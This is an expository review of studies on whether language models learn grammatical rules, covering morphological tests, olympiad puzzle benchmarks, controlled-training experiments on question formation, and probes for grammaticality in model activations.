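English words have few endings, which limits how demanding an English wug test can be. A Turkish noun can have several suffixes in a fixed order. "Evlerimizde", for example, means "in our houses" and consists of "ev" (house), "ler" (plural), "imiz" (our) and "de" (in). In *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024), Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues gave models a Turkish or Finnish root with its suffixes in scrambled order and asked for the finished word. In a second version, they replaced the root with an invented one and told the model which real word it stood for.

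GPT-4 did best of the models tested, but in Turkish it scored 43 percentage points below native speakers on real roots and 51 points below on invented ones. The gaps in Finnish were 41 and 49 points. GPT-4's scores fell by about ten points when the roots were invented, while the speakers' scores fell by no more than three.

Most of GPT-4's difficulty therefore had nothing to do with new words. Even with real roots, its score fell almost to zero as the number of suffixes in Turkish words rose to seven. Human speakers showed no such decline, though some would be natural because there are 5,040 ways to arrange seven suffixes and only two ways to arrange two. When the researchers listed the suffixes in the correct order, the models' scores rose by up to 20%.

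In Turkish, 79% of GPT-4's wrong answers with invented roots were ungrammatical words, compared with 31% with real roots. With real roots, it more often wrote a valid Turkish word that didn't use the suffixes it had been given. Ismayilzada and colleagues take this as a bias towards familiar words. If they are right, correct answers with real roots may also overstate how well GPT-4 could combine suffixes.

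Awkward word fragments don't seem to explain the low scores. The researchers repeated the Turkish test with words split according to GPT-4's own vocabulary, and the results barely changed. But they did this only with real roots, so the effect of fragments on invented words remains uncertain. The human scores come from just two speakers per language, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

### Speaker numbers and grammatical complexity

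On a simpler test, models do about as well as people. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) tested six models and 160 people on the plurals of 30 invented nouns in each of four languages. The older model BERT failed almost completely. The other five did not differ significantly from people in Catalan, Greek or Spanish, and did better than people in English, where the human average was 84.8%. Four models got every Spanish plural right.

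The five models were most accurate in Spanish, followed by English, Greek and Catalan. This nearly matches the order by number of speakers, except that English has more speakers than Spanish. It matches less closely the order from simplest to most complex grammar, which Pantelidou and colleagues give as English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. They compared the two explanations using the Akaike information criterion, a measure of how well a statistical model fits the data. Speaker numbers scored 277.9 and complexity scored 290.7, and a lower score is better. They conclude that the models depend mainly on the amount of training text and resemble human competence only superficially.

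The result is plausible, but four languages are too few to separate the two explanations with much confidence. Nobody measured the amount of training text, so speaker numbers stood in for it. Some of the Catalan errors were spelling mistakes that people also made, such as "fronjes" for "fronges". Better results in languages with more text also don't show how a model forms plurals, since both rules and analogies have to be learned from examples.

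The invented nouns also made analogy unusually easy, because the researchers created them by changing the first consonant of a real noun. "Hospital" became "rospital", for example, so a model could get "rospitals" right just by knowing "hospitals". Both people and models sometimes gave the plural of "sungus" as "sungi" instead of the expected "sunguses", which shows that they were drawing an analogy with "fungus" and "fungi".

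### A Spanish pattern that models simplified

Invented words can also show that a learner has learned a simpler pattern than the one in the language. The Spanish verb "poner" (to put) has the stem "pon-" in most of the present tense, as in "pones" (you put). It changes to "pong-" in "pongo" (I put) and in every form of the subjunctive, the set of forms used for wishes and doubts, such as "ponga". The "I" form and the subjunctive share this stem for no apparent reason of sound or meaning.

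Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026), in *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, trained small transformers on tables of Spanish verb forms. The three best designs learned the irregular pattern for real verbs absent from the training data, even when only a tenth of the training verbs followed it. The researchers then tested the transformers on invented verbs from an earlier experiment with 107 Spanish speakers. In each test, they supplied two forms of a verb, with alternating stems such as "bus-" and "but-", and had the transformer produce a third.

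When only a tenth of the training verbs followed the pattern, these three designs produced the expected stem in 79% to 88% of the subjunctive tests, but in at most 4% of the tests of the "I" form. They had learned that the subjunctive has a special stem, but did not extend it to the "I" form. The speakers, by contrast, produced the expected stem more often in the "I" form (37%) than in the subjunctive (27% to 29%). Tests that used only real verbs would not have revealed this difference.

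Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues acknowledge that the invented verbs use consonant changes that don't exist in Spanish, so the unfamiliar sounds may have caused the models' errors. That doesn't easily explain why the same models did so well on the subjunctive. The speakers' percentages are also low, and it isn't clear that they had a firm rule either. These small networks learned from only 232 verbs and no ordinary text, so the result is not direct evidence about large language models.

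### Learning a language from one book

In all of these tests, the model has already learned from text or word lists in the language. A stricter test would use a language whose rules are also new to it. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues chose Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. It has almost no presence on the web, but a linguist has written a grammar of it. The researchers gave models material from the grammar, a word list and some translated sentences, and asked them to translate new sentences.

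They scored the translations with chrF, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of characters it shares with a correct one. The best model scores were 44.7 for translation into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

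A grammar book contains explanations of the rules and example sentences with translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Seth Aycock and colleagues tested the two separately and found that almost all the improvement in translation from giving a model the book came from the examples. An ordinary translation model trained on such examples did about as well as a large language model with the book. They found much the same for Nepali and Guarani. Grammatical information was more useful for other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. For those tasks, the best prompt was a summary of the language's grammatical features.

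A good translation score is therefore poor evidence that a model can read a rule and apply it. The model may have inferred rules from the examples, as children do without reading explanations. But it may also have looked up words and imitated the most similar sentence, and chrF can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures grammar only indirectly. If the correct translation is "The keys are rusty" and the model writes "The keys is rusty", its output still contains ten of the correct sentence's fourteen pairs of neighbouring letters, ignoring spaces. In a longer sentence, the same error would lower the score even less.

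### Puzzles in disguise

Linguistics olympiads are competitions in which school students work out rules of an unfamiliar language from a handful of examples. The answers are usually exact words or phrases, so a solver can't get far with roughly the right vocabulary. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) describes LingOly, an early benchmark of 1,133 problems at five levels of difficulty, taken from 90 UK Linguistics Olympiad puzzles. Its weaknesses are that the puzzles and their solutions are online and that a model may already have learned something about the languages.

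*LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) disguises the spelling of words in its puzzles so that models can't rely on already knowing the language. For example, a puzzle might give the Turkish words "ev" (house) and "evler" (houses), then "at" (horse) and "atlar" (horses), and ask for the plural of "dal" (branch). The answer is "dallar", because the vowel in the suffix here matches the vowel in the noun. A model that knows Turkish could answer without looking at the examples. Replacing each letter consistently with another turns the examples into "og" and "ogkop", and "im" and "imkip", and the plural of "fik" is now "fikkip". The puzzle requires the same reasoning, but the model can't have read the answer anywhere.

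Many puzzles depend on which sounds belong together, so some replacements would change the reasoning needed to solve them. Experts therefore designed the disguises, and two olympiad medallists checked that the puzzles could still be solved. The benchmark has 6,995 questions, counting each part separately, and gives no credit for partly correct answers. The best reasoning models scored around 60% on the original puzzles and just under 50% on the disguised ones. Knowing the languages or remembering the puzzles therefore probably helped them with the originals, but they could also solve many puzzles without either.

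A disguise can make a puzzle harder for other reasons, though. Strange letter combinations are hard to read and remember, and a model may break them into unhelpful fragments. *LingOly-TOO* estimated this effect in a randomised trial with 172 people, whose scores were 5.7% lower on the disguised puzzles. If that figure is in percentage points, as much as half of the best models' drop could come from difficulty that affects people too. But unusual spellings may not affect models and people equally, so we can't simply subtract the human figure from the models' drop.

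The disguise also changes only the spelling, so a plural suffix that copies the noun's vowel would still be familiar to anyone who has studied Turkish. *UNVEILING* (2025) reports that eight of ten older models scored significantly higher on ordinary puzzles when the puzzles' grammatical features also occur in English. Models may therefore solve some disguised puzzles by recognising a type of rule, as experienced human contestants surely do.

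Newly written problems don't need to be disguised. In an earlier test, *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*, yongzx found that GPT-5 Pro did much worse on linguistics problems than its results in mathematics would suggest. With web access, it could solve nearly all of them, which shows how easily published solutions can spoil a test. *The IOL-AI Challenge* used the unseen problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, and members of the official jury graded the answers by the same criteria used for students. Claude Opus 4.8 earned a score equivalent to a gold medal. Two systems limited to 30 minutes on a single modest graphics chip scored in the range of the bottom 5% of contestants.

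The gold-medal result removes most of the doubt that a language model can discover unfamiliar rules from a few examples and apply them to new words. The problems were new, although the languages may not have been, and the solver had to produce exact answers. The result is evidence of explicit knowledge. But like a correct syntax tree, it doesn't show how the same model chooses a verb in ordinary English text, where the model doesn't need to work anything out.

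## Experiments that control what the model was trained on

An invented word is new to a model, but the model may already have seen similar sentences. Developers rarely release their training text, so outsiders cannot tell how many sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" a commercial model was trained on. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by choosing the text and training a model on it themselves. If they delete every example of a construction and the model still handles it, the model must have generalised from something else. They can also keep only sentences that fit both a structural rule and a shortcut, then test the model on new sentences where the two give different answers to see which one it learned.

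### Two ways to form a question

To turn "The zebra does chuckle" into a question, English speakers move the auxiliary, or helping verb, to the front: "Does the zebra chuckle?" A learner could conclude that the first auxiliary moves, or that the auxiliary of the main clause moves. Both rules work for "The newts do see my yak who does fly". They give different results when the subject contains an auxiliary of its own, as in "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle":

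- Moving the main-clause auxiliary: Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?
- Moving the first auxiliary: *Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?

Chomsky made this a standard example of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. He claimed that children hardly ever hear questions that would show which rule is correct, yet all of them learn the main-clause rule.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained small recurrent networks with a vocabulary of 75 words to copy sentences and to turn them into questions. Sentences with an auxiliary inside the subject appeared only in the copying task, so the training data never included their questions. When the networks later had to form those questions, they nearly always began with one of the two auxiliaries in the sentence, and the auxiliary they used showed which rule they had learned.

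In a second task, the networks changed past tense to present, again after training on sentences that fit both rules. Given "my zebra by the yaks swam", they could write "swims", which agrees with the subject, or "swim", which agrees with the nearest noun. The table shows how often several network designs followed the structural rule, as the median percentage over 100 training runs. Attention lets a network use earlier words as it writes, selected by position or content.

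| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2 | 4 |
| GRU | 1 | 4 |
| GRU, attention by position | 78 | 0 |
| Simple recurrent network, attention by content | 64 | 0 |
| GRU built around the correct phrase structure | 99 | 94 |

Two of the ordinary designs mostly moved the right auxiliary but matched the verb to the nearest noun, so their success on questions did not come from a general preference for structure. The question task alone would not have revealed this. The simple recurrent network with content-based attention scored anywhere from 17% to 90% on questions, depending on the random numbers used in its training.

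Only the network built around each sentence's correct phrase structure followed the structural rule in both tasks. Its design did not force this result, since it also learned the first-auxiliary rule perfectly from text that supported only that rule. An ordinary network trained on text with brackets around the phrases scored only 35% on questions and 0% on tense. McCoy and colleagues concluded that generalising as people do may require built-in syntactic structure, at least for a learner that has only text.

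### Questions in speech to children

Invented sentences, such as those about zebras, leave out most of what a child hears. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks and transformers to predict the next word in 8.5 million words of real speech to children. For comparison, American children hear roughly 10 to 33 million words by age three.

The models then ranked six questions built from one statement, such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try". Two of the six follow rules that depend only on sentence structure. One is the correct "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", and the other repeats "did" before "try", a mistake that young children also make. Transformers ranked one of these two highest for 27% of the statements and recurrent networks for 26%, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random.

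The models most often chose questions like "*Has the dog who has seen a boy try?" Yedetore and colleagues count this choice as partly following a rule about word order, because the question begins with the statement's first auxiliary. But "has" is wrong only because it needs "tried", and seven words separate it from "try". A model that tracked only nearby words would not detect the error. The result is good evidence that the models had not learned the structural rule, but weaker evidence that they had learned to move the first auxiliary.

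In another experiment, the researchers trained the models on about 11,000 pairs of statements and questions from the same speech. On ordinary sentences, the models nearly always began the question with the right word. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, they followed the first-auxiliary rule more often than the structural one, but their behaviour depended on which auxiliaries the sentence contained. With some pairs of auxiliaries, they usually began the question with the same word wherever it stood in the statement, a pattern that neither rule describes.

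Yedetore and colleagues take their results as support for the view that children are biased towards structural rules. They also note that children have information the models lacked, such as intonation and what the speaker is looking at.

### When transformers choose the structural rule

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, returned to the artificial sentences and varied what the network learned to predict. The networks in the 2020 study had learned to predict only the output, which is the finished question. A language model also learns to predict every word of the statement before it. Small transformers trained as language models moved the main-clause auxiliary in 76% of the deciding questions on average. With four other training objectives and many settings, the best average was 60%. Next-word prediction was also the only objective that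 gave high scores on all five tasks, which included German questions and subject-verb agreement.

A recurrent network also switched to the structural rule for questions when it learned by next-word prediction. The failures that McCoy and colleagues reported therefore came at least partly from the training objective, and a network can learn the structural rule without built-in phrase structure.

The averages combine very different results. Some runs reached 100% and others fell well short, although the data and the design were the same. The transformers also began to follow the structural rule only late in training. They handled ordinary questions perfectly long before they got right the questions that distinguish the rule from the shortcut, so a researcher who stopped training early would have concluded that they had learned the shortcut.

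During training, the networks contained both rules. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer that answered 30% of the deciding questions correctly and switched off some of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Switching off one set of heads left a smaller network that answered every deciding question correctly. Switching off another set left a network that got them all wrong but still handled ordinary questions. The same procedure failed on untrained networks, so it had not created the rules itself. When the researchers added 10,000 deciding examples to the 100,000 examples in the training text, they could no longer find a part of the network that followed the first-auxiliary rule. The question of whether a network "has the rule" may therefore have no simple answer, because a network that scores 30% can contain both a complete rule and a complete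 shortcut that compete.

To explain why transformers would favour structure, Ahuja and colleagues wrote several small grammars for sentences with subject-verb agreement and calculated a cost for each:

cost = −log P(G) − log P(D | G)

The first term is higher for grammars with more rules. The second is the surprisal of the data under the grammar, where the data are sentence types such as "article, singular noun, verb". This is the same trade-off as in Katzir's sum of the length of a hypothesis and the length of the data after the hypothesis is used to compress it. The table gives the sum of the two terms for a varied set of sentences and a much less varied one.

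| Grammar | 120 sentence types | 12 sentence types |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases; verb agrees with subject | 367 + 639 = 1,006 | 169 + 34 = 203 |
| Word by word; verb agrees with nearest noun | 619 + 616 = 1,235 | 190 + 30 = 220 |
| List of every sentence type | 4,567 + 574 = 5,141 | 281 + 30 = 311 |
| Any kind of word can follow any other | 58 + 2,297 = 2,355 | 51 + 121 = 172 |

With 120 sentence types, the grammar with phrases gives the most compact description of the data, because it can describe a phrase once and use that description for both subjects and objects, while the word-by-word grammar has to repeat it. With only 12 types, a grammar that allows almost anything gives the most compact description. The transformers' behaviour fit this pattern. When trained on 50,000 sentences from the more varied set, they chose the structurally correct verb nearly every time. When trained on the same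 number from the less varied set, they showed no preference between the two agreement rules.

The comparison uses hand-written grammars and very few training sets, so it is suggestive at best. Still, it is some evidence that a network trained only to predict text has some tendency to find a compact rule. It may also help explain the poor results with child-directed speech, where sentences average five words and vary less in structure than those in written text.

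### Removing a construction from the text

English allows "a beautiful five days", an odd construction in which "a" goes with a plural noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) trained transformers on 100 million words of text. They found the construction 2,448 times in that text, in about 0.02% of the utterances. To get a test item right, a model had to score the correct phrase higher than four faulty versions, including "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days".

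Models trained on the full text got about 70% of the items right. New models trained on the text without any of the 2,448 examples still got 47%. Bigram and four-gram models trained on the full text got none. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, the probability of winning four coin tosses, but this is too low because the four comparisons all involve the same correct phrase. A model that ranked the five versions at random would put that phrase first 20% of the time. The 47% is well above either figure.

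In another version of the text, the researchers changed every example of the construction to a wrong order, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this version got only 37% of the items right for the wrong order, but about 43% right for the real construction, even though they had never read it. Something in the rest of the text evidently supported the real construction.

Misra and Mahowald also removed related phrases to test whether these had helped the model learn the construction. Some of these phrases treat a plural amount as a single thing, as in "a few days" or "six months is a long time". They reported the effect as a change in probability, not in accuracy. Removing both the construction and phrases of this kind made new examples of the construction 36.5% less likely on average, while removing a large amount of unrelated text lowered their probability much less. Removing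 phrases like "the usual forty dollars" had almost no effect, although they look most like the missing construction.

The frequencies of neighbouring words also had a large effect. After "a" or "an", adjectives are about 15 times as common as numerals, which favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". When the researchers evened out the two frequencies, the scores of both the transformers and a four-gram model fell. The transformers had clearly generalised, since they had no examples to remember, but they seem to have combined several partial patterns, at least one of which involves no phrase structure.

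*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes a broader use of this design, which Abhinav Patil, Jaap Jumelet and colleagues call filtered corpus training. For example, researchers can delete every sentence in which a prepositional phrase modifies the subject, such as "The keys to the cabinet are rusty". They then train a model on the remaining text and test whether it still gives "are" a higher probability than "is" in that sentence. Across the constructions that Patil and colleagues removed, filtering had little effect on the judgements of either type of network they trained.

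This is strong evidence that models don't succeed by storing examples of each construction. They could still be using the first-noun shortcut, which also gives the right verb in the sentence about the cabinet. A model could learn that shortcut from sentences like "The keys are rusty."

### Hints about a new word

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, added sentences instead of removing them. They inserted invented words into 16 million words of Wikipedia text, up to 100 times each, and varied how directly the new sentences showed a word's behavior. Suppose the test is whether a small transformer prefers "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself". The most direct evidence is the correct sentence itself. "Wug is painting herself" is less direct, with the same structure but other words, and "wug judges her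 work" is the least direct.

The models learned from the identical sentences, although some patterns took many more repetitions than others. Sentences with the same structure but different words helped for about half of the seven patterns tested and failed for the rest. Evidence from sentences with a different structure rarely helped, and in one case it made the models less accurate. To show that an invented verb takes an object, the researchers used sentences such as "every lion hunts what no prey can wug", in which "what" is the object of "wug". The more of these sentences a model read, the more often it wrongly preferred "some trees wugged" to "some trees wugged the car", apparently because it had learned that nothing follows "wug".

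Oba and colleagues conclude that small models are much worse than people at using indirect evidence. That conclusion is fair for the verb, but this test measures something different from the removal studies. Choosing correctly between "herself" and "himself" requires both the rule and the gender of "wug", so a model can fail for lack of either. The hint is also ambiguous, because in "wug judges her work" the work may belong to someone else.

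In a check the researchers ran with no added sentences, the models chose the right verb for an invented subject 62.2% of the time when nothing marked the word as singular or plural, and 83.3% of the time when plural nouns carried the usual "-s". The models could apply agreement to a word that was not in their training data, provided its form showed its number.

### Testing at the scale of childhood

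Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, removed material from the training text and also limited the text to child-sized amounts. Their benchmark, PoSH-Bench, covers four patterns that linguists have used to argue for innate knowledge: question formation, limits on where question words can come from ("islands"), which nouns "himself" and "herself" can refer to ("binding"), and the contraction "wanna". For example, one can say "Who do you want to laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?"

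About three-quarters of the training text was transcribed speech. In one version, the researchers removed every sentence that directly settles which rule is right. In another, they put such sentences back at their natural rate, about 0.2% of sentences for question formation and 0.07% for binding. The table shows the percentage of minimal pairs that models got right after training on 50 million words. Chance is 50%.

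| | Transformer, examples removed | Transformer, examples restored | Five-gram model, examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 53.8 | 54.1 | 56.9 |
| Binding | 65.1 | 62.1 | 43.1 |
| Islands | 72.2 | 76.2 | 61.4 |
| "Wanna" | 84.9 | 75.2 | 74.6 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn all four patterns to some degree from indirect evidence. The results in the table support this conclusion for binding and islands, where the transformer did well without direct examples and clearly beat the five-gram model. The results for question formation do not, because the five-gram model did better than the transformer. The transformer's score of slightly above 50% is therefore not a sign that it learned a structural rule. Removing the direct examples made no difference, but this means little because the transformer had learned almost nothing about these questions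 even with them.

The figures for "wanna" changed the most, even though the text had contained no direct examples of that pattern to remove. This is a reason to be cautious about small differences. Yang and colleagues suggest that deleting other questions made "wanna" relatively more common.

They also write that child-oriented text taught question formation better than Wikipedia did, but in their reported accuracies Wikipedia did better at every size. After 50 million words, for instance, the transformer trained on Wikipedia scored 58.7%. In a 1987 experiment, children aged between about four and a half and six did much better, forming such questions correctly 80% of the time, although producing a question is a different task from ranking two.

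Bazin and colleagues' review of this research argues that small models have neither refuted nor proved the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Researchers disagree about what text is realistic for a child, and the share of child-directed speech in the reviewed training sets ranges from none to all. Most of the models also go through the same text three to ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. These are good reasons to be cautious about using the models to draw conclusions about children, but they matter less for whether a particular model has learned a rule.

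### Artificial and impossible languages

When researchers invent the whole language, they know exactly which rules produced the training text. *From Parallels to Divergence* (Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) expresses the content of real English sentences in 96 artificial languages. The languages differ in word order, in how they mark subjects and objects, and in how they turn an event into a noun phrase, as English does in "John's destruction of the city". For each language, the researchers trained three models from scratch, each the size of the smallest GPT-2, and tested them on minimal pairs for 34 grammatical patterns.

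In simple clauses, the models chose the right order of subject and verb every time and the right verb ending more than 99% of the time. Their preferences among the simple systems resembled those of human languages. For the more complex systems the resemblance was only partial, and the models also learned combinations that are rare or unknown in human languages.

A model could answer some of these items correctly without a rule about phrases. One pair contrasts "He likes readingca bookob" with "*He likes readsca bookob", where "-ca" marks an object. A verb ending in "-s" never takes "-ca" in that language, so a model could reject the second sentence even if it had learned only which endings occur together.

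Other experiments use languages that people supposedly could not learn. Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues altered English text, for example by shuffling the words or by placing a marker of the verb's number four words after the verb. GPT-2 learned ordinary English more easily. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the most important comparison was flawed, because neither of the rules it compared depended on phrases. Imry Ziv and colleagues then tested more languages and alterations, and found that GPT-2 learned most of the altered versions as easily as the originals. This dispute is about whether models learn as people do. A model that reliably put the marker four words after the verb would have learned a rule, though not one known in any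 human language. A model might also find English easier only because related words in English tend to be close together, which would be little evidence of whether it represents phrases.

### From small models to large ones

Training a model dozens of times is practical only if the model is small. The transformers in Ahuja and colleagues' main experiments had between 12 and 25 million parameters, and even the larger models in these studies were trained on at most a few hundred million words. Failures at this scale may not carry over to larger models. In PoSH-Bench, a transformer with GPT-2's architecture scored 51.9% on question formation after training on 100 million words, while the original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7%. GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on all nine of the benchmark's subtypes.

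A model's tendency to use structural rules can depend on how much text it was trained on. In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), Alex Warstadt and colleagues trained models on tasks that could be solved using either a structural feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", or a surface feature, such as whether "the" comes before "a". Models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly used the surface feature. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion, used the structural one with some regularity. According to Bazin and colleagues, most entries in the first BabyLM competition, which allowed at most 100 million words, also tended to use the surface feature on this test.

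Successes in small models are easier to extend to larger models, because they show that next-word prediction can lead to a structural rule without built-in phrase structure. But nobody controlled GPT-5.4's training text, which very probably contained many questions like the one about the zebras, so its score could reflect either generalisation or direct examples. When Ahuja and colleagues added such questions to their training text, their small transformers learned the structural rule perfectly within a few thousand steps. However, the added questions made up about a tenth of that text, a far larger share than in ordinary English.

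## Evidence from inside the model

Many language models have public parameters, so anyone can run them and record the intermediate numbers they compute, called activations. For each token in a sentence, a transformer keeps a list of activations, often thousands of numbers long, and each layer updates the list. The final list for the latest token determines the probabilities for the next token. If a model has anything like an agreement rule, some of its activations after "The keys to the cabinet" must reflect the plural subject and make "are" more likely.

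Researchers can read a model's activations to see what information it has about a sentence, or change them to see what information affects its output.

### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. To test whether a model represents that a subject is plural, a researcher runs a few thousand sentences through it, saves the activations just before the verb in each sentence, and labels each set "singular" or "plural". A typical probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "plural" if the total is above a threshold. Training adjusts only these weights and leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences.

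A high probe score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. After "The keys to the cabinet", a probe might also detect that "cabinet" is singular. The model could need that information later to choose between "it" and "them", but the verb form should not depend on it.

The probe may also have learned the task by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, every word gets a random label, so that "dog" might always belong to class 7 and "table" to class 3. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

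selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy. If it also gets 92% of the random labels right, it could have memorised the part of speech of each word in the same way. If it gets only 60% of them right, more of its success must come from the activations. Researchers prefer very simple probes partly because they can memorise less.

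He, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, used a different control. They trained probes on minimal pairs, then repeated the training with a fixed list of random numbers in place of each sentence's activations. A probe that did well on random numbers had its real score reduced:

corrected score = real score × 2 × (1 − score on random numbers)

In the study by He and colleagues, probes reached 97% on syntax, whereas the same models scored only 56.1% when asked which sentence was better. The researchers treat the probe's score as a measure of what the models know, which seems too generous. Their control is the probe's score on random numbers, where 50% leaves the real score unchanged and 60% lowers it by a fifth. Random numbers contain no trace of a sentence's words, so this control can't expose a probe that relies on particular words. The probes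 were trained and tested on the same sets of minimal pairs, including BLiMP. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues had solved several of BLiMP's templates by choosing the sentence without "ever", a rule that a probe could easily learn from the activations.

### A direction for grammaticality

It is harder for a probe to succeed this way if it has to recognise errors of a kind it was not trained on. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, ran such tests on 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. They used about the simplest probe possible. They took the last layer's activations at the punctuation mark that ends each sentence, and averaged them separately for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The probe is the difference between the two averages:

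θ = μ₁ − μ₀

probability that the sentence is grammatical = σ(θ · x)

Here μ₁ is the average for grammatical sentences, μ₀ is the average for ungrammatical ones and x is the list of activations for a new sentence. The dot means multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, which is above 0.5 whenever the total is above 0. Before these calculations, Li and Kim subtracted the average activations for the relevant punctuation mark, so that the probe could not just react to question marks.

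Suppose, for example, that each sentence has two activations, and that two grammatical sentences have (3, 1) and (1, 1) while two ungrammatical ones have (−3, 0) and (−1, −2). The averages are (2, 1) and (−2, −1), so θ is (4, 2). For a new sentence with activations (1, −1), the total is 4 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, so the probe classifies the sentence as grammatical. Mathematicians call a list like θ a direction because it points from the ungrammatical average towards the grammatical one.

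Li and Kim calculated θ from 1,600 sentences in the LI-Adger dataset of linguists' examples, then tested it on each of BLiMP's 67 sets. They repeated this 100 times with different samples and compared the results with those of probes trained on shuffled labels. They counted a set as a success if the real probes were significantly more accurate than the shuffled ones, by at least five percentage points. The number of successes ranged from 9 sets (13.4%) for the smallest model, Pythia 14M, to 63 (94.0%) for Qwen3 14B. Every other model succeeded on at least 27 sets, and larger models generally did better.

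These rates are less impressive than they sound, because a probe with shuffled labels should score about 50%, so a probe can count as successful at 55%. In the five models with the clearest results, the successful probes for English averaged 66.6% accuracy. The direction contains information about grammaticality, but it is far from reliable for judging a single sentence.

Li and Kim also trained probes on one BLiMP set at a time and tested them on others. A probe trained on errors with "ever", for example, might be tested on agreement errors. On average, 55.9% of the combinations succeeded, and leaving out combinations from the same area of grammar lowered the rate by only about two points. A trick that works on one template, such as looking for "ever", can't explain this. The timing was also right, since probes for sentences like "*These dogs likes to jump" worked from the error ("likes")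 onwards but not on the word before it. The direction was not completely general, though, because accuracy at the end of the sentence was 6.6 points higher when the training and test errors came from the same area.

### Grammatical, likely or plausible

A probe that seems to detect grammaticality might only be detecting probability, since these models usually give the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. To test this, Li and Kim trained probes on grammatical sentences from the 20% of sentences with the lowest string probability and ungrammatical sentences from the 20% with the highest. A probe that relied only on probability would learn to label unlikely sentences as grammatical, so it should fail on ordinary test sentences.

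The probes' accuracy hardly changed. The largest drop in a model's average was 3.19 percentage points, and some models' averages rose. Except in the smallest models, nearly all the probes that had succeeded with ordinary training still succeeded. This is good evidence against Katzir's claim that a language model can only distinguish likely sentences from unlikely ones. It does not rule out every explanation based on probability, because a string's probability depends heavily on its length and on rare words. A short sentence made of common words can be probable as a whole and still contain one word that is very improbable in its position. The probe may partly be detecting that word's low probability.

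The direction overlapped somewhat with plausibility. Li and Kim used 26 datasets that contrast sentences in other ways, such as whether an event is plausible, a statement is true or a scene is easy to picture. Probes trained on grammar succeeded on 11.2% of these contrasts, and probes trained on the other contrasts succeeded on 11.5% of the grammar sets. When grammar probes trained on plausible sentences were tested on implausible ones, their accuracy fell by about one point on average, and 90.2% of the successful probes remained successful.

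To find out whether grammaticality was merely part of some general sense that a sentence is good, Li and Kim removed the overlap. If φ is the direction for plausibility or one of the other properties, the corrected probe is

θ′ = θ − [(θ · φ) / (φ · φ)] φ

With θ = (4, 2) and φ = (0, 1), for instance, θ′ is (4, 0), which gives no weight to the activation that φ depends on. The corrected probes did about as well as the originals. When the researchers instead subtracted an average of directions from other grammar probes, the probes could no longer recognise errors. The probes therefore overlap with plausibility but don't depend on that overlap.

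Wang, Qiu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) without using linguists' examples for training. They copied 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged the copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. "What is his usual food, Nelly?" became "What his, Nelly?", which looks nothing like a typical BLiMP error. They trained probes to tell the originals from the damaged copies in six models with one to nine billion parameters.

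On BLiMP's pairs, the probes picked the grammatical sentence 80% to 88% of the time, compared with 75% to 80% for average log probability per token. On subject-verb agreement, the probes scored 88% to 97%. They were also better at classifying single sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.79, compared with about 0.6 for probability and 0.5 for guessing. Probability did better than the probes on pairs that differed only in plausibility. Probe scores and probability were weakly to moderately correlated (0.09 to 0.47).

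Wang and colleagues present this as a reply to Katzir, and their results support it, although probability was still more accurate than the probes in some areas, such as sentences with omitted words. Their probes may have been more accurate than Li and Kim's partly because the probes could use the best layer, usually one in the middle of the network. Li and Kim deliberately used a simpler method and only the last layer.

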